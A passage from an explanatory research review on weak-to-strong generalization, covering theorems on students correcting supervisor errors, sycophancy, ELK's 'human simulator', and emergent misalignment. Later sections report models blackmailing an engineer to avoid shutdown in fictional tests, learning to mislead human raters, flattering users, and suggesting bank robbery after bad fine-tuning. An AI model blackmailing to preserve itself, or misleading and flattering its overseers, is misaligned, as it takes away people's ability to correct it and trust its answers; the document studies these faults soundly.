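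Suppose c is 0.85 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews. The paraphrases of those reviews then include more than 76% of the wrongly labelled ones. Since the student treats paraphrases alike, it must get these right too, even though it was trained on the wrong labels for them. To copy every label, it would have to treat many correctly labelled reviews differently from their paraphrases.

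The theorem puts an upper limit on the student's error among the cases of one class that the supervisor labelled:

student's error ≤ d + e × (1 − 1.5c) + u × 2e / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the supervisor's error rate, d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor, and u is the share of cases where the student isn't robust. If c were zero and the student were robust everywhere, the limit would be d + e, a limit that holds for any student. Expansion lowers the limit through the middle term, and the last term raises it for a student that treats similar cases differently. The theorem also requires that d and u are not too large.

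If e is 11%, c is 0.85 and d is 12%, the first two terms come to 9%. This is below the supervisor's 11%, so the theorem guarantees an improvement as long as the student is robust in all but about 7% of cases.

### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews. Their student was a simple classifier that worked from a pretrained model's representation of each review. To measure expansion, they used language models to paraphrase reviews so that "incredible" became "horrible", or the reverse, without changing the review's verdict.

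| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Highest error the theory allows | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected many of the rule's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was high. Expansion was lower on positive reviews, so the theory did not guarantee improvement there, and the student showed none in the worst run. Still, its average error on positive reviews over the five runs was about 31%, slightly lower than the rule's.

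The limits in the table come from a tighter, more complicated version of the theorem, which is why the first is 5% rather than 9%. They leave out the term for cases where the student isn't robust, so they are estimates rather than guarantees. The researchers' method of measuring expansion could also have missed the groups of reviews with the fewest useful neighbours. The rule labelled only 6% of reviews, so this is a small test of the theory.

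A second student, whose only input was which words occurred in each review, was exactly as accurate as the rule on the reviews the rule labelled. It classified all the remaining reviews as negative.

The first student also got about 86% of the negative reviews and 75% of the positive ones right among the 94% of reviews that had no label. Lang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for unlabelled reviews. If a robust student is wrong about a group of them, it must also be wrong about their labelled paraphrases. Most of those paraphrases have correct labels, so the student will often disagree with its supervisor. A student that rarely disagrees with its supervisor therefore can't be wrong about many unlabelled reviews.

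In the ideal case, the unlabelled reviews connect to correctly and wrongly labelled ones in exact proportion, and the student is robust everywhere. If the student is wrong on a share r of the unlabelled reviews, it disagrees with the supervisor on a share r of the correct labels and 1 − r of the wrong ones. Its overall disagreement rate is then d = e + r × (1 − 2e), where e is the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time and the student disagrees with it 14% of the time, the student is wrong on 5% of the unlabelled reviews.

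This theory also refines the distinction between random and systematic errors. The rule's errors are entirely systematic, yet the student more than halved them on negative reviews. Whether a student can correct an error depends on whether the cases it treats as similar are labelled correctly. The errors of the moderator who takes every sarcastic post for a sincere one would be harder to correct, because the posts most like a sarcastic post are other sarcastic posts, which have the same wrong label.

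### When the student can't reproduce the supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take a geometric approach. Their models predict numbers, and they measure error as the average squared difference. They call the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

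If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point in space. The points the student can reach form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth also lies in the region and that the region is *convex*, meaning it contains the average of any two of its points. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the student's squared distance from the truth is therefore smaller than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between student and supervisor. The region is convex if, for example, training adjusts only the last layer of a network.

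When Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, larger misfits went with larger gains, but the exact inequality didn't hold. In a comparison of eight supervisors for one property, the best supervisor's student should have had an error of at most 0.90, but its error was 1.07. A second version of their theorem allows for this by adding terms for limited data and for a true function that the student can't quite represent. The inequality was still useful for choosing a supervisor, since the one with the lowest predicted student error did produce the best student.

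The assumption that the truth is within the student's reach matters a great deal. In experiments where the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened when the larger network remained the student but both networks had too little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, where a model gives a probability to each answer. Their version also requires that the student be able to represent the truth, and that it minimize its disagreement with the supervisor, measured in the reverse of the usual direction. This mostly penalizes the student for favouring an answer to which the supervisor gives a low probability, whereas ordinary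 training mostly penalizes it for giving a low probability to an answer the supervisor favours. The gain is in the probability the student gives to correct answers, which can rise without the student getting more answers right.

A supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. In an example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. For the simplest kind of student in the paper, the error is the sum of the supervisor's errors that the student can represent and the part of the truth that it can't. Suppose the supervisor's error of 5 splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student misses 2 of the truth whatever labels it gets. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error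 is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that the students in Lang's and Charikar's proofs cannot fit their supervisors' labels exactly. Such students may only have a different inductive bias from their supervisors, without being stronger. Medvedev and colleagues instead study students that could copy their supervisors perfectly but stop training early.

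Here, the student and supervisor are both networks with two layers. The first layer is random, and training adjusts only the second. The student's first layer is much wider than the supervisor's, so the student can represent more functions. Each function is a sum of simpler patterns, and the student learns some patterns faster than others. After training for a time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern in the supervisor's labels, where λ is the speed for that pattern and e is about 2.718. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a pattern with a speed of 1, but only 5% of a pattern with a speed of 0.01.

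The proof assumes that the truth consists only of patterns the student learns quickly. The supervisor is too narrow to represent these cleanly, so its labels also contain traces of many patterns the student learns more slowly, which are errors. If training stops at the right moment, the student has learned the truth and hardly any of the errors. With further training, it eventually copies its supervisor exactly. This resembles a result from Burns and colleagues, in which a student's accuracy rose and then fell during training.

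Oliveira and Paquette describe the same trade-off by splitting the student's error into two parts. One part comes from what the student hasn't yet learned about the truth, and it shrinks with training. The other comes from chance features of the particular supervisor, and it grows. The best time to stop training balances the two, and it depends on how complicated the truth is. If the truth includes patterns that the student learns slowly, stopping early keeps it from learning those as well.

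### Penalties, pretraining and too many labels

A *penalty on complexity* can have the same effect as stopping early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses models that predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs, with a penalty on large weights. The best penalty for the supervisor is the amount of noise in its training data multiplied by the number of inputs and divided by the number of training examples. A supervisor with a smaller penalty learns some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot do better than the supervisor.

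A student can outperform even a supervisor with the best penalty of its kind if the student uses a different kind that suits the task better. For example, the student's penalty might discourage large weights except on the inputs that matter. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a real model could get such an advantage from its design or pretraining.

They also describe a task with an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels and still retain the hard part. The student then fills a gap in its supervisor's knowledge and doesn't need to resist any errors.

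Pretraining is essential in Yao and colleagues' model, where the student has to find one direction among very many. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the true one, typically within about a degree of 90° in 10,000 dimensions. For the hard tasks they consider, a student that starts there learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining moves the starting direction close enough to the true one for the labels to guide the student towards it. Their proof guarantees this only when the student starts within a few degrees of the true direction, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50° away.

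In this model, the pull towards the truth weakens as the student gets closer, but the supervisor's errors may keep pushing the student away with constant force. If the pull is μ times the student's distance from the truth and the push is φ, the two balance at a distance of φ/μ. The proof doesn't guarantee any progress beyond that point, which would explain why later pretraining copies in the team's experiments levelled off before they became perfect.

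A student doesn't need any of these advantages, however. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student that has the same capacity and training method as its supervisor and trains without a penalty until it fits every label. This student can still outperform the supervisor if it gets the right number of labels. When there are fewer labels than weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels, and the student takes the one with the smallest weights, which leaves out part of what the supervisor learned. With too few labels, the student loses too much of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's noise. The range of label counts that works can be wide, narrow or split in two, depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary.

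More labels can hurt large models too. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

But more labels aren't always harmful. Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more capacity than its supervisor and found that extra labels helped under conditions where the student's size, not the number of labels, limited what it learned.

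### How far can a student get ahead?

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on improvement. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette derive a slightly stricter limit, the full square, from formulas that approximate the errors of such networks. Under that limit, the student's error can fall to about 0.01 at best if the supervisor's is 0.1, and to about 0.81 if the supervisor's is 0.9. A student can therefore remove most of a good supervisor's error, but only a small fraction of a nearly useless supervisor's.

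Students can get close to this limit when the truth contains patterns of only one level of complexity. If it mixes simple and complicated patterns, the best time to stop training differs between them, and the improvement can be smaller. Medvedev and colleagues prove that even in a chain of any length, where each student trains the next, the last student's error is at least a quarter of the square of the first supervisor's error.

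These limits apply to networks with a random first layer, which have no knowledge from pretraining. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for a pretrained language model.

### Which of the children's explanations do the proofs resemble?

Lang and colleagues' student behaves rather like a child who regularizes, since both follow the majority among cases they treat as alike. Statistical learning describes that step well. But a student must also identify which reviews mean the same thing, and the one that used only words did not. The successful student gained this ability from pretraining, so its success depended on a prior as well as on the statistics of the labels.

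The other proofs mostly resemble the account based on innate bias. A restricted set of functions, a penalty on complexity and a habit of learning some patterns first all make the student favour certain rules before it sees any labels. The benefit of having few labels is closer to the suggestion that children regularize because their memory is limited, since in both cases a limit on what the learner takes in can filter out noise.

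The students in these results do only half of what the Bayesian account describes. A penalty on large weights works like a prior that favours small ones, but none of these students estimates how often its supervisor is wrong, or about what. So each student would learn the same thing from the same labels whether they came from an expert or a beginner.

The proofs fit large language models poorly. Several cover only students that train just their last layer or predict numbers from a fixed set of features. Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when they trained the whole network, which these proofs don't cover. Yao and colleagues let their student learn its own features, but it has to find only a single direction.

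It is also hard to check whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real task. Lang and colleagues needed correct labels to measure expansion. Li and Cai construct an example in which everything a researcher could observe without correct labels is consistent with two possible truths. The student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one and 3 lower under the other.

A large model can also represent far more of its supervisor's errors than most of the students in these proofs can. If it can learn those errors as easily as the truth, and it trains long enough on enough labels, none of these results guarantees that it will correct any of the errors.

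## When does a model learn what its supervisor would say instead of what is true?

Two supervisors can be equally accurate and still teach a student very different things. To test this, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors as a small model's labels. They started from correct labels and flipped some of them, choosing which to flip in different ways:

- at random
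- on the longest questions, or on the shortest
- on the questions that a strong model, trained on correct answers, was least sure about
- on the questions that this strong model most confidently got right

The students' results varied enormously from one set to another. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly started to copy them. When students trained on the small model's own labels, they often improved for a while and then began to learn its mistakes.

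The researchers also made the supervisor's answer as easy as possible to copy by writing it into each question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With the confidence term, which rewards a student for keeping its own answer, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students knew as much as before, so the drop must have come from copying being easier.

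### Copying in ordinary training

Students also copied errors that nobody had made easy to copy. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 out of 100 yes/no questions and the student agrees with it on 80, they must share at least 10 mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but on the chatbot preference task, students much larger than their supervisors got worse as training went on. These findings are compatible because a large student can copy fewer mistakes than a small one and still copy more of them the longer it trains. The researchers would expect a student trained on unlimited labels from its supervisor to imitate it perfectly.

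The researchers tried stronger penalties on complexity, extra random noise in the labels, and training the student to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question, but none of these obvious remedies helped. The failure of the paraphrase training is a little surprising, since according to the theory based on expansion, a student can correct errors because it treats paraphrases alike. Perhaps the students already did this without the extra training.

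A student that learns its supervisor's errors can still contain the right answers. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct answers to train a simple classifier to read the right answer from the student's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy rose from 72% before the student trained on the supervisor's labels to 78% afterwards, so the flawed labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the student. At 78%, it was also more accurate than the student's own answers.

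### When imitation explains the labels better

A Bayesian calculation can illustrate why more teaching might lead to more copying. The numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't weigh rules in this way. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 posts and gets 10 wrong, and the student considers two rules:

- **The truth plus random slips.** The supervisor gives the right answer 90% of the time and slips at random on the rest.
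- **Imitation.** The supervisor gives the right answer except on a certain kind of post, which it always gets wrong.

If the imitation rule fits, it predicts all 100 labels with certainty. The rule with random slips gives them a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 1 in 130 trillion, which is roughly the chance of 47 coin flips all landing heads. Encoding the labels therefore takes about 47 more bits under the rule with random slips.

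But the imitation rule is longer, because it has to describe the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the student's prior for a rule halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. With 100 labels, the student should then prefer imitation if describing the mistakes takes fewer than 47 extra bits. With 1,000 labels and 100 errors, that limit rises to about 470 bits, while the description stays the same length. The student should therefore learn a pattern of mistakes that takes 200 bits to describe if it has 1,000 labels, but not if it has only 100.

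Random errors are different because the only way to describe them is to list them. Stating how many of the 100 labels are wrong, and which ones, takes about 51 bits, which is over the allowance. With 1,000 labels, the list takes about 474 bits, which is still slightly over the allowance. So more labels don't make imitation worthwhile when the errors are random.

A more accurate supervisor also gives the student less reason to imitate. With one error in 100 labels, the allowance is only 8 bits.

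The length of the description depends on what the student already knows. For a model pretrained on human writing, "answer as a person would" may take very few extra bits to describe. "Repeat the answer given" took almost none when the question included the supervisor's answer.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model that knows more than people might learn to tell them only what they would believe anyway. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake. To predict that video accurately, the AI must have worked out that the theft would happen, even though the video doesn't show it.

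The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person who saw the video would believe.

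| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of case, both reporters get the same score, so the labels don't determine which one the developers will get. If it also contains the third kind, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the person's mistake. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help, since the human simulator always gives the answer they would give.

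Even rare labeling mistakes could matter. Christiano and colleagues think that if training needs 10,000 labels, it can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If it needs a billion, people may have to label all of them without a single error. They are still fairly optimistic about getting good enough labels. For example, developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and train another AI to point out how that person might be mistaken.

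They are more worried about the case where the labels are perfect and the two reporters tie. Developers would then need some other reason for training to favour the direct translator, and the researchers found a possible flaw in each one they considered:

- **Penalize complexity.** A human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, so the direct translator may be simpler. But if the AI reasons in terms of atoms, translating its knowledge into facts about diamonds could be more complicated than simulating a person.
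- **Penalize waiting for the video.** A direct translator can answer once the AI has worked out that the theft happens, while a human simulator has to know what the camera will show. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as the camera is rigged.
- **Reward answers that vary with the AI's internal state.** Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers this idea, from the organization that published the original report. A human simulator could pass by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

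### How likely is a human simulator?

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with a conceivable failure. Their examples show that a human simulator is possible but don't show that it is likely. They accept that a reporter trained on easy questions might well answer hard ones honestly too, since the most natural way to answer may be to use what the AI has already worked out.

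In a LessWrong discussion of *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, one critic questions whether training would find the reporter with the best score. The critic argues that rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answers, so a flawed reward need not produce a model that exploits the flaws. On this view, a model that learned to answer honestly early in training might continue to do so. This is a fair objection to treating the human simulator as inevitable, but the students on the preference task did learn something closer to the truth first, and further training then pulled them towards their supervisors' errors.

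The finding that larger students copy fewer errors is also somewhat reassuring, but only if people's mistakes are as hard to predict as a small model's.

### Models that agree with the user

Chatbots already show a related fault called *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Like a human simulator, a sycophantic model gives a person's opinion in place of the truth, but it may only repeat a belief the user has stated, without working out what the user would conclude from the evidence.

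*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?" Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids counting such corrections by using only questions that a model gets right repeatedly, even when the answer options swap places. Models still gave in to a user's wrong opinion on some of these questions, and did so more often when the user pressed them over several rounds. The problem extends beyond factual questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

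Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on human preferences could cause this. Their idealized version of the training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose that 73% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. A standard reward model then scores agreement one point higher. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 54% of the time with β at 1, 76% with β at 2 and 90% with β at 3. Training can therefore exaggerate the raters' bias, much as Simon used the mistaken vehicle handshape more often than his parents did. A model that was already almost sure of the truth changes much less. If it agreed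 1% of the time before training, it will agree 2.7% of the time with β at 1.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that models' behaviour shifted in every setup they tested. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from increasing.

However, preference training may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly published models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The table gives the three models' average score on each test, and a higher score means more sycophancy.

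| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present once the models had learned from example answers. The opinion test offers only two options, so a model that ignored the user's view might agree with the user about half the time, but the scores are well above that.

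These results are consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours agreement. They also suggest that better raters alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a student can learn sycophancy by imitating sycophantic example answers.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A model trained on approval might also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, with rewards meant to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

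People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read.

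*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) found serious problems with that paper's experiment. The code had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model was given none of the story. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

The critics then repeated one version of the story task with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but unlike the original, it didn't lose accuracy while gaining reward. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming models.

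*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from the original team. They say that the reward model wasn't given the story because real people don't have time to check long documents either, and that many developers truncate long texts. That is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how chatbots usually turn out, but better evidence about what happens when neither the student nor the supervisor can see what makes an answer right. In that situation, a correct answer couldn't reliably earn a reward, though a persuasive argument still could. When both could see the story, the student learned to answer correctly.

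### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Developers often check human labels by comparing several raters. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that checking their agreement won't reveal. Li and Cai prove a similar result for simple students, that disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they share.

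Their work also shows why the most accurate supervisor may be the wrong choice. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 5, of which the student can learn 4, and supervisor B has an error of 8, of which the student can learn only 1. A's student ends up with 3 more error than B's, but a developer who weighted the supervisors by accuracy would rely mostly on A.

Li and Cai prove that a small number of correct labels can reveal which supervisor is better for the student, even when unlabelled examples can't. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many ways the resulting students could differ, not on how complicated the student is. There are always fewer of these ways than there are supervisors.

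These proofs don't cover language models when developers fine-tune all the weights, but the same idea suggests a practical test for larger models. Developers could train a student on each supervisor's labels, then compare the students instead of the supervisors on a few questions with known answers. Even those few answers would be hard to get for work that nobody can check.

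## When does a model go beyond its supervisor and get it wrong with confidence?

A student can copy its supervisor's errors, but it can also go wrong, with no sign of doubt, even when every label and reward it received was correct.

### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play it. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so running to the end of the level earned the same reward as going for the coin.

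The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents.

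An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by chance. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little evidence was enough to correct the agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues put the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter it over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

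In another maze, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and nothing in the training showed that the designer did.

### A gap in Claude's safety training

Language models can make the same kind of error. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests they acted on their own and used tools such as email. The training was consistent with both "behave well" and the narrower rule "behave well in chats".

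Kutasov and colleagues think that the models filled this gap with what they had learned in pretraining, which included science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to the chat training also helped, even though the tools were useless for the user's request.

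The researchers also considered whether some other part of training had rewarded bad behaviour. They think it hadn't, because behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence, since that further training used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful. Those runs can't show what rewards for coding or other work might have taught the model.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

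In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers intend.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they trained one copy of GPT-4o on correct advice and others on incorrect advice. Only the incorrect advice made the model misaligned. When they asked the copy trained on incorrect car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

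Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than training on obviously wrong advice. That would be a problem for oversight, because a weak supervisor is likely to miss subtle errors. However, models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers scored as incoherent, so the difference may not mean much.

The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. When Wang and colleagues used training data written by people instead of generated by a model, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

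*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from Betley and colleagues' study. Training on secure code did not make the model malicious, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. In the second control, the model learned to write the same flawed programs, so the flaws alone can't explain why the original model turned malicious.

### Why the request might matter

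A Bayesian student would treat each example as evidence about the kind of assistant that would write it. Suppose a malicious assistant puts a flaw in half of its programs, while a well-meaning one does so by accident in 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. If those odds start at one in a million, six flawed programs make them even, and a seventh makes them ten to one in favor of malice. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the odds stay at one in a million.

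This explains the control well, but it leaves out a third possibility, an assistant that writes flawed code but otherwise behaves well. That assistant would fit the training just as well as a malicious one. A Bayesian student would generalize to bank robbery only if its prior favored general malice over this narrower fault. Pretraining could give it that prior, because people in the training text who secretly sabotage a stranger's program are seldom kind and honest otherwise.

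Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed the context of bad examples more directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then tested the model without the instruction. In a simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in capitals but in English.

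The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write the code. Tan and colleagues then compared two longer instructions with very similar wording. Telling the model that its code often had subtle errors reduced the misalignment, but telling it only that users often ask for code did not.

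The researchers also found emergent misalignment after training on answers that were merely odd, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect, and the "evil" instruction again reduced the misalignment. They suggest that the model somehow treats the odd answers as malicious, and that the instruction "explains away" the malice, so training no longer has to change the model's general character to account for it.

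### Inference or surprise?

Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on inferring motives. Training changes a model more when the examples are ones it was unlikely to produce. If an instruction already makes the model speak Spanish, the Spanish examples teach it little, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour everywhere.

These explanations are hard to separate because an instruction that accounts for an answer usually also makes the answer more likely. A second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that instructions worked better the more strongly they brought out the behaviour before training, which favours the surprise explanation. A better test would use instructions that account for bad answers without making the model more likely to give them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions naming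 a harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the untrained model refused. If instructions like these still stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, the model would probably be inferring something about why it was seeing the examples.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after it was trained on bad advice. One of the features that became more active seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

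This is compatible with the Bayesian account, since the toxic character could be the hypothesis that the student adopts. An experiment with reinforcement learning gives some further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any, and it still became misaligned. A reward is only a number, so the model probably already had an idea of a malicious character.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This erosion may contribute, but Wang and colleagues got equally strong effects when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

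The best evidence against a literal Bayesian reading is that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In the invented calculation above, each sound program only about doubles the odds of good intentions over malice, so 200 of them could never outweigh 6,000 flawed ones. Either a real model gives far more weight to recent examples, or its confidence in its new character was never as high as its answers suggested.

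Inoculation is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that a later instruction describing the kind of code the model writes could still trigger the malicious behaviour. The evidence supports the Bayesian account's prediction that the reason for an example matters, but it doesn't show that the model reasons about its teacher.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

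Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining tends to produce them even if the training text contains no errors. They turn the model into a judge of statements by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and show that

share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2m − v/w − δ

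Here m is the judge's error rate, v is the number of valid statements, w is the number of false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so v/w is about 0.003. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, at least 38% of the birthdays the model states will be false.

A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. A model that has never read the date can't work it out, and one that has read it only once may not do much better. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very badly.

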